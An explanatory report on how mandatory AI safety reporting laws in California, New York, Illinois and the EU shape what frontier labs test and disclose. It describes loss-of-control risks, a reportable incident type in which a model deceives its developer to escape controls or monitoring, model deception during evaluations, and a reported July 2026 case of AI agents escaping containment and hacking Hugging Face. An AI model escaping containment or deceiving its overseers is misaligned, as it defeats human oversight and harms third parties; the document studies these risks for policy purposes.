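# How mandatory safety reporting changes what AI labs choose to measure

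## What labs reported voluntarily and what the law now requires

Mandatory safety reporting is the legal duty of the largest AI developers to disclose how they assess the severe risks of their models. Until August 2025, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose whether, when and how to publish their safety tests. Since then the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and analyse rather than do one job, to report on such tests. California followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

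Most of the measurements behind these reports come from the developers or from outside testers they invite. A law that makes a company report on its own tests can therefore change those tests. The company may test more carefully because others will read the results. It may also concentrate on the topics the law lists, or avoid a test whose result it would rather not disclose. The strength of these pressures depends on what the law requires, and the laws' requirements differ more than their shared terms suggest.

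### Tests, thresholds and the documents that describe them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each law sets its own threshold, usually based on the amount of computation used in training. Before releasing such a model, the developer (or "lab") normally runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. A high score on these tests indicates greater risk, unlike a high score on the benchmarks that companies advertise.

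Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model would substantially help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. It recruits people with basic training in biology, randomly divides them into two groups, and gives everyone the same laboratory planning task, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Before the test, the lab sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it says it needs stronger safeguards. The threshold might be that people with the model get twice as many critical steps right as people without it. If the difference stays below the threshold, the lab releases the model with its ordinary protections. Otherwise, it has to add filters against such requests, guard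 the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) more closely, or hold back the release.

The outcome of such a test depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' efforts to get a model's best performance. Poor instructions, too few attempts or a lack of tools can make a capable model look harmless. A result below the threshold is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried.

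Labs publish two kinds of document about their safety practices. A safety framework covers all of a lab's frontier models and explains how the lab assesses severe risks and what it does about them, including its thresholds and the safeguards for each. A system card is released with a single model and describes that model's tests, results and safeguards. A reader can compare the two to check whether the lab followed its framework for that model, at least as far as the lab's own description goes.

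### Voluntary reporting, 2023 to 2025

AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards for models with higher levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks over the following months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that would include thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies.

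No regulator enforced the promises, so each lab decided for itself which risks to cover, how much of a test to describe and when to revise a threshold. California's legislature gave the resulting unevenness as a reason to legislate. According to the statute's findings (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature later adopted almost the same sentence. The lawmakers thus made an existing practice compulsory instead of designing a system of tests from scratch, which largely explains the shape of the American laws.

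### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley describes it in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Risk assessment duties fall almost entirely on large developers. Other frontier developers must only publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents.

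A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics. Several of them bear directly on measurement. The framework has to describe how the developer:

- defines thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them
- reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
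- assesses the risks of its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework that a lab writes to satisfy a law like this one is a compliance framework, and the lab may also keep a separate voluntary framework.

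For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report under SB 53, at or before release. The general term for such a document is a model report, meaning an account of one model's risk assessment that a law or code requires. A large developer's report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and any other steps the framework required. The reportable risks, which the law obliges a lab to assess or describe, are those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty, so a lab that already publishes one voluntarily could continue to do so. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material,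 but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Because the requirement covers only "any assessment," a developer that has made none has nothing to send, and it doesn't have to make one unless its own framework commits it to doing so.

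### New York and Illinois

Amendments made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resemble California's SB 53. According to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amended version, which replaced most of the text, on 27 March 2026. The two laws have the same thresholds, 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that they require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

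The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the California statute requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Whether the extra words produce fuller documents will depend on a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. Developers also need the office's agreement to use any schedule other than quarterly for the confidential internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the developer choose the schedule.

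The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its rules for the framework and transparency report follow California's almost word for word, although the summaries of assessments must also appear in a machine-readable format. From 1 January 2028, the act requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy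 of the audit report.

The similarity between the three laws is probably deliberate. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set, with each state adding to the previous state's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A lab may therefore be able to use one compliance framework in several states with small changes, but a weakness in California's wording is likely to recur in other states' laws.

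### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025 for newly released models, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering a recall.

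The Act states the duties briefly, and the voluntary EU Code of Practice gives the detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta is not listed. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters say they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that the computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

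In the chapter itself, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. As in California, signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model. The European model report has to go much deeper. It must contain:

- all evaluation results that are relevant to the model's systemic risks, with an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model
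- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an official can look at the model's behaviour as well as its score
- a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or a justification for having used none.

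This document is mainly for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. The office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version first. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. By contrast, developers in California must publish summaries of their assessments of released models, and only the internal-use assessments stay confidential.

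### Incidents, deadlines and penalties

All four regimes also require labs to report when something goes wrong. The American laws define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so a lab does not have to report deception it finds in such a test as a critical safety incident.

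The deadlines and penalties for the three states come from the statutes and, for the Illinois penalties, from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The European deadlines come from Samwald and colleagues, and the fines come from the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
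| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death), 15 (other serious harm) |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

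In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have duties. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

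A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that counts as large under SB 53. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of 10 billion dollars is 300 million dollars. If labs responded only to fines, the EU's duties would probably affect their decisions about testing far more than SB 53's. Publicity may narrow the gap, because a state attorney general's lawsuit over AI safety would harm a lab more than the fine alone.

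The public will learn about incidents mostly in aggregate. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised report each year starting from January 2027, and New York and Illinois follow in 2028 and 2029.

### Describing tests, running tests and meeting a standard

These laws contain three kinds of duty that are easy to confuse. A duty to describe tests requires a developer to disclose what it tested and how. A duty to run tests requires it to do the testing. A duty to meet a standard requires the testing to be good enough or the product to be safe enough. For example, a car maker with a duty to describe would publish whatever crash tests it chose to run. Under a duty to test, it would have to run crash tests, and under a duty to meet a safety standard, its cars would have to pass them.

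SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach a list of topics. It does not specify any test, number of attempts, level of elicitation or score. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises only the topics, so two labs can cover the same topic with completely different tests. It also sets no level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. Even for national and international standards, a developer only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them.

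SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework includes a promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the developer is legally required to run that test. The law can therefore compel only testing that the developer has already committed to in writing. The developer can also reduce those commitments, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. This gives labs a reason to be careful about what they promise, which could lead them to plan better or to use vaguer language.

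The RAISE Act has the same structure. It expressly invites the new office to consider further requirements on reporting and publication, so any additions would most likely make labs describe more of what they do. The Illinois audit makes a lab's promises harder to neglect, because an outside auditor will compare them with what the lab did, but it does not change what the lab has to promise. The auditor examines compliance and internal controls and has no duty to test the model, so a lab whose framework promises little could pass by following it.

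Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This applies even to companies that have not signed the Code. Under the Code, signatories carry out a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, though they can reuse earlier work that still holds. Their evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

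The phrase "state-of-the-art" also requires labs to meet a standard for the quality of their tests, including elicitation. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix, testers must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. They can do so by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A lab that asks a model a few questions and reports that it found nothing would fall short of this standard, but in California it could comply by describing that effort truthfully, unless its own framework promised more.

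The Code does not settle what counts as state of the art, however. It gives examples of methods, from question sets to studies of how much a model helps human novices, but does not list compulsory tests. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as best. The standard can therefore rise when one lab improves its methods, or stall if none does. The AI Office has to judge whether a given test was good enough. The drafters urged the Commission to enlarge the responsible unit to 100 staff for such work, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

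The Code also contains a standard for the model's safety. It allows signatories to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again. But each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as under-elicitation. It must justify all this to the AI Office. This is considerably more than California requires, but no regulator in the four regimes decides what level of risk is acceptable.

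The differences also make it harder to compare labs before and after the new laws. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the European safety chapter, and a large developer that sells its models worldwide will usually have to comply with both California and EU law. If such a lab tested more thoroughly in 2026 than in 2024, the European duty to run tests is at least as plausible a legal cause as SB 53, which took effect only five months later.

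## How a duty to report can change what is measured

SB 53 lets developers choose their tests but requires them to describe what they did. Such a law can still change the tests, because people often change their behaviour when someone measures it or reports on it, which sociologists call reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the yearly ranking in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which counted in the ranking, and this changed who studied there. Some schools also moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the formula left out, which mainly changed the schools' scores.

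Anthropic has described a similar pressure on its own testing. Under its earlier safety framework, the company would have had to add very costly safeguards or even pause development if it declared that a model had reached a higher capability threshold. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company concluded that this gave it an incentive not to make such a declaration. Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's rewrite, also wrote of "wrong incentives" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This is evidence of a motive and doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged any model. Anthropic also set the rule itself, so the pressure can arise without a regulator.

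### Goodhart's law, selective disclosure and surface compliance

Three other ideas overlap with reactivity, and each describes a different fault in a safety report.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and argue that the name covers several distinct failures. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the pressure distorts the activity being measured. In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

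The same thing could happen in AI if officials judged labs by how often their models refuse a known set of dangerous biology questions. A lab could train its model to refuse those questions, and the model would score well even if it still answered them when they were reworded. Both laws describe damage to a measure, but reactivity also includes improvements, such as when a lab redoes a careless test properly because a regulator will read the result.

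In selective disclosure, the lab runs tests and withholds some of the results. Suppose it tries three ways of prompting a model to plan a virus experiment and publishes only the result from the one that produced the weakest plan. The lab knows what the model can do, but its readers don't. In deliberate non-testing, the lab chooses not to run the test, so it has no result to withhold.

Surface compliance means filling in a required heading without doing the measurement it suggests. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches real cases to legal rules, describes the documentation for Mixtral 8x7B, a model that Mistral AI released in late 2023. The documentation contained benchmark scores but little about safety testing. Mistral had no duty to report at the time, but if a large developer published a similar document today as its transparency report, that would be surface compliance.

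The fault need not be deliberate. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. If that is right, a lab could test diligently and still report evidence that can't support its conclusion under a heading such as "risk of losing control of the model".

Someone who reads only the published document often cannot tell these faults apart. The random samples that the EU Code requires make surface compliance harder to hide. Detecting selective disclosure requires access to the lab's full records, and even those may not show why the lab never ran a test.

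### Why effort moves to the reported task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a standard economic account of how measuring one part of a job affects the rest. They consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

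The model supports the opponents when the tasks compete for the same attention. More time on one task makes further time on the others more costly to the worker, so a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer can then do better with a smaller reward. If there is no error in measuring the first task, the best reward per unit of effort on it is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

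B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured task rises. If more effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is lower than B₁. The best reward can even be zero, in which case a flat salary works best. People can still do the unmeasured task under a flat salary, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay.

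Although a reporting law pays no bonuses, it gives labs more reason to run tests that others will see, through publicity, questions from regulators and the threat of penalties. Labs' incentive to run tests they don't have to report stays the same.

### A lab with ten researchers

Suppose a lab has ten researchers and assigns R of them to risks it must report and U to risks it need not report. It values the result at a√R + b√U, where a and b represent how much the lab gains from each kind of work. The square roots express diminishing returns, so the first researcher on a problem adds more than the fifth.

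The lab gains nothing by moving another person between reported and unreported work when a/√R equals b/√U, so R/U = (a/b)². If a and b are both 1, the lab puts five people on each kind of work. If a reporting duty raises a to 2, the ratio becomes four to one, and the lab puts eight people on reported work and two on the rest. The value of the unreported work, √U, falls by 37 per cent, although the lab considers those risks no less important than before.

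Hiring can bring unreported work back to its original five researchers, but that work now gets only a fifth of the team, so the team would have to grow to 25. A lab could therefore double its testing staff, report more tests than ever and still have fewer people than before working on risks the law doesn't cover.

The figures depend on the assumptions. The doubling of a is an illustration, not an estimate, the square root is one of many ways to model diminishing returns, and real researchers can't all switch between virology and software security. A company may also protect some work from the pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a lab, this could mean a separate team with its own budget.

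The most important assumption is that the two kinds of work are separate, but much of the skill in testing carries over from one to the other. Software that gives a model better tools and more attempts at a biology task can do the same in a test of whether the model manipulates people. If the reporting duty leads the lab to build such software, and this raises b from 1 to 1.5, the split is about 6.4 to 3.6 instead of 8 to 2. If b rises to 2, the split returns to 5 to 5, and both kinds of work are worth twice as much as before. If b rises above 2, the lab would assign more people to the unreported risks than to the reported ones.

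Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula likewise implies that the employer should reward the measured task more strongly when effort on one task makes the other easier (that is, when C₁₂ is negative). Whether a reporting law narrows a lab's attention therefore depends partly on what the lab builds to comply. Reusable testing tools would help with unlisted risks, but hours spent formatting documents would not.

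A shift towards reported work may be what legislators intended, since they listed catastrophic risks to make labs pay attention to them. The shift is harmful if the neglected risks matter as much to the public, or if no one else is studying them.

Attention may have moved towards capability tests before any law required reports. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter estimated that about 60 per cent of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans built on such tests and on commitments tied to their results. Another thought this estimate was too high. Both were giving impressions, but their exchange is a reason not to assume that labs and researchers spread their attention evenly until 2025.

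### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

Suppose a lab's system card described eight dangerous-capability evaluations in 2025 and fourteen in 2026. This would prove that the lab disclosed more, but the lab might have run just as many evaluations in 2025 without reporting them all. Even if it did run more in 2026, the law might not be the reason.

Comparing figures from before and after a policy can easily mislead. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, examined a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut that began after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that the weather or safer cars might have contributed. Yearly deaths had also swung by similar amounts before, and a record year is usually followed by a lower one whatever the government does.

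He then looked at more years and at four comparable states. Deaths also fell in those states in 1956, but over the next three years they fell faster in Connecticut. He concluded that the crackdown had some effect, though the original comparison could not have shown it.

Changes in record-keeping are the greater danger for AI safety reports. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because his reforms included better record-keeping. Recorded homicides, which are harder to leave out, hardly changed. A reporting law also changes record-keeping. If labs begin to write up tests they used to run but not mention, their system cards will get longer while their testing stays the same. A fair comparison therefore needs details that fuller reporting alone can't produce, such as more participants in a trial, more attempts per task or tests of a risk the lab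 had not examined before.

### Other causes of change

Even a real change in testing may have nothing to do with the law. At least six other causes are plausible:

- Stronger models need harder tests. A lab whose new model solves every task in its old hacking test has to replace the test, with or without a reporting duty.
- Competition can push a lab to match a rival's safeguards, or to shorten its testing so that it can release a model sooner.
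- Customers and investors may ask for evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that companies building on a model can use its developer's framework to judge the liability they might take on, while investors can use it to judge their exposure to AI risks.
- Lawsuits over harm to users give a lab reason to test for the harm in question, even if no reporting law lists it.
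- A change of strategy, such as a decision to sell to hospitals or to automate the company's own research, creates new risks to assess.
- Labs can act on drafts of a law before it takes effect, and they may have helped to write it or supplied the practices on which it is based.

The starting point for measuring SB 53's effect is uncertain. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with safety frameworks had announced them that year, before the law took effect. Some companies may have been preparing for the European and Californian rules, while others may have been keeping the promise they made in Seoul in 2024. If preparation was common, a comparison of 2025 with 2026 will understate the law's effect, because the 2025 figures already include some of it.

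### Evidence that would point to the law

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If several labs adopted the same new test within weeks of a legal deadline, with no major model release to explain it, that would strongly suggest the reporting duty caused the change. One lab revising its framework is much weaker evidence. Anthropic issued the third major version of its framework on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the main reason it gave was that it would fall behind if competitors did not match its commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, before any of the reporting duties began, so revisions were already routine.

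The lack of a sudden change would not rule out an effect of the law either. Campbell warned that the effects of a reform introduced gradually cannot be distinguished from those of other changes happening at the same time. Labs knew of the European and Californian duties before anyone could enforce them, so they had time to adjust gradually.

Wording shared by a law and a lab's framework is more specific evidence of the law's influence, provided that the law used it first. Williams and Freund describe the labs' own frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules, so lawmakers may have taken a shared phrase from a lab. SB 53's numerical definition of catastrophic risk would be such evidence if it first appeared in a lab's documents after the legislature published the bill.

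Anthropic's new risk reports are a less certain case. They are due every three to six months, which matches California's usual quarterly summaries at one end and the EU's six-monthly updates at the other, and Williams and Freund find their contents broadly consistent with what both regimes expect. The match suggests that Anthropic had the legal duties in mind, but it could also have chosen the interval for convenience. Wording copied from the law shows only that someone at the lab read it, and is little evidence of an effect on testing unless the tests changed as well.

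Comparing companies that signed the EU Code with those that did not could help separate the Code's effects from general trends. Stronger models and competition affect both groups, so a change found only among signatories would point towards the Code as the cause. But the companies chose whether to sign, and those that did may already have been improving their tests. Campbell describes the same problem with pupils who take Latin. They go on to gain more English vocabulary than their classmates, but they may have been faster learners anyway. A researcher would need several years of documents from before the Code to check whether the two groups were already moving apart.

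The comparison also can't measure the effect of the law as a whole, because a company that hasn't signed still has duties under the AI Act and, if it is large enough, SB 53. There is no equivalent of Campbell's neighbouring states either. A lab usually develops one model for the whole American market, so California's rules affect what it does for customers in Texas too. Each group has only a handful of companies, so one unusual lab could change the result.

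Comparing different risks within the same lab avoids some of these problems, because the company, its budget and its models are the same. If the lab's tests became more thorough for the risks the law lists but not for other serious risks, the law would be a more likely cause than a general increase in caution. Stronger models could still produce that pattern if they raised the listed risks faster than the others. The evidence that the law caused the change would be stronger if the change also followed a legal deadline and appeared in the lab's records of its tests as well as in its published reports.

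## Which risks and which models get measured

California's and the European Union's reporting rules cover different risks. Harmful manipulation, for example, is only on the European list. If reporting duties narrow safety work to what must be reported, we would expect labs to keep testing for the listed risks, neglect the others, and add new categories mainly when a law names them. One can first check this prediction against the risk categories in the labs' safety frameworks, but a lab can list a risk without testing for it, so its testing needs to be checked too.

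### What California and the EU list

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and by how a model contributes to it. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. One of the four concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing one | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making them easier for people with little skill |
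| Cyber offence | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks by people |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
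| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No fixed number |
| Other risks | None | Signatories must look for further systemic risks |

The two cyber entries would lead to different tests. If a criminal group uses a model to find weaknesses in a power company's network and then carries out the attack itself, the Code covers it, but SB 53's cyber entry doesn't, because that entry covers only attacks the model makes without meaningful oversight. A lab that designed its tests for California alone could measure how well the model attacks a network by itself without measuring how much it helps a human hacker.

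The single-incident requirement excludes more harms. A model that contributed to 400 deaths, one at a time, would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though contributing to 51 serious injuries in one chemical attack would qualify. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot therefore fall outside the definition, however many there are. So does influence on an election, which causes neither casualties nor property damage. Manipulation could count only under another category in the statute, such as theft by false pretences if an unsupervised model tricked people out of more than a billion dollars in one scheme.

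SB 53 also disregards information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This gives labs a reason to compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for compliance in both California and the EU, makes this kind of comparison. A model reaches the middle of its three CBRN tiers when it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as new chatbots become ordinary tools.

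Besides the four risks named in the European list, signatories must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A lab could therefore have to assess discrimination, but only if it first concludes that its model poses that risk on a systemic scale.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. California said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law covers both cyberattacks and loss of control, so the hack probably fell short of the minimum harm, as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below a billion dollars. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that the same incident was reportable under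 the EU AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### The labs' categories before and after

The next table compares the frameworks that five companies published before the European duties began on 2 August 2025 with later ones. The later ones include Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Of the five companies, only Meta did not sign the Code's safety chapter.

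| | Before August 2025 | Since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy. Version 2, April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control. The Preparedness Framework continues |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025: CBRN, automated AI research | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025: cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control; by July 2026 also harmful manipulation. Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
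| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research. Version 2, February 2025: CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment | Version 3, September 2025: CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, misalignment, harmful manipulation |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026: the same, plus loss of control |
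| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework, February 2025: malicious use, loss of control | Risk Management Framework, August 2025: malicious use, loss of control |

Counting each company's voluntary and compliance frameworks together, no list in the table became shorter after the reporting duties began, and four of the five became longer. At the level of headings, then, the table does not support the claim that reporting narrows safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still treat automated AI research as a serious risk, even though SB 53 does not name it and the Code mentions it only as one possible source of loss of control.

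The new headings seem much more likely to come from the law. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, and these are the four crimes in SB 53. Its definition of cyber offence follows the Code almost phrase by phrase. Both texts predate OpenAI's document by months, so OpenAI must have borrowed from them rather than the reverse. OpenAI also describes the framework as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements".

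Meta's additions fit the same explanation, since the company added loss of control, which California lists, but not harmful manipulation, which only the Code lists. But Meta is a single company, and it might have added loss of control anyway because its rivals were already writing about it. xAI fits less well, because it signed the Code's safety chapter but its August 2025 framework kept the two broad categories of its draft, with no heading for manipulation.

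### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the best test of whether listing a risk in law changes what labs measure, because labs disagreed about it before the law listed it. In a typical experiment, researchers ask volunteers for their opinion on, say, a tax proposal. Some volunteers then talk with a model instructed to change their minds, while others read a neutral leaflet. The researchers ask again and compare how many people in each group changed their opinion.

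Suppose 12 per cent of people change their minds after talking with the model and 8 per cent after reading the leaflet. The model's effect is then 4 percentage points, or 400,000 people if a campaign reached ten million with the same effect. The experiment can estimate the 4 points, but not how many people a campaign would reach or whether the effect would last outside the laboratory, where people can end the chat and opponents can reply.

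OpenAI has changed its approach to measuring persuasion more than the other labs have. Under its first Preparedness Framework, it tracked persuasion as one of four risks and rated its models on it. In the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI compared political texts written by the model with texts by people and gave the model a medium rating. In later tests, one model tried to coax money or a codeword out of another. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, a month after a draft of the Code had proposed harmful manipulation as a named risk. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

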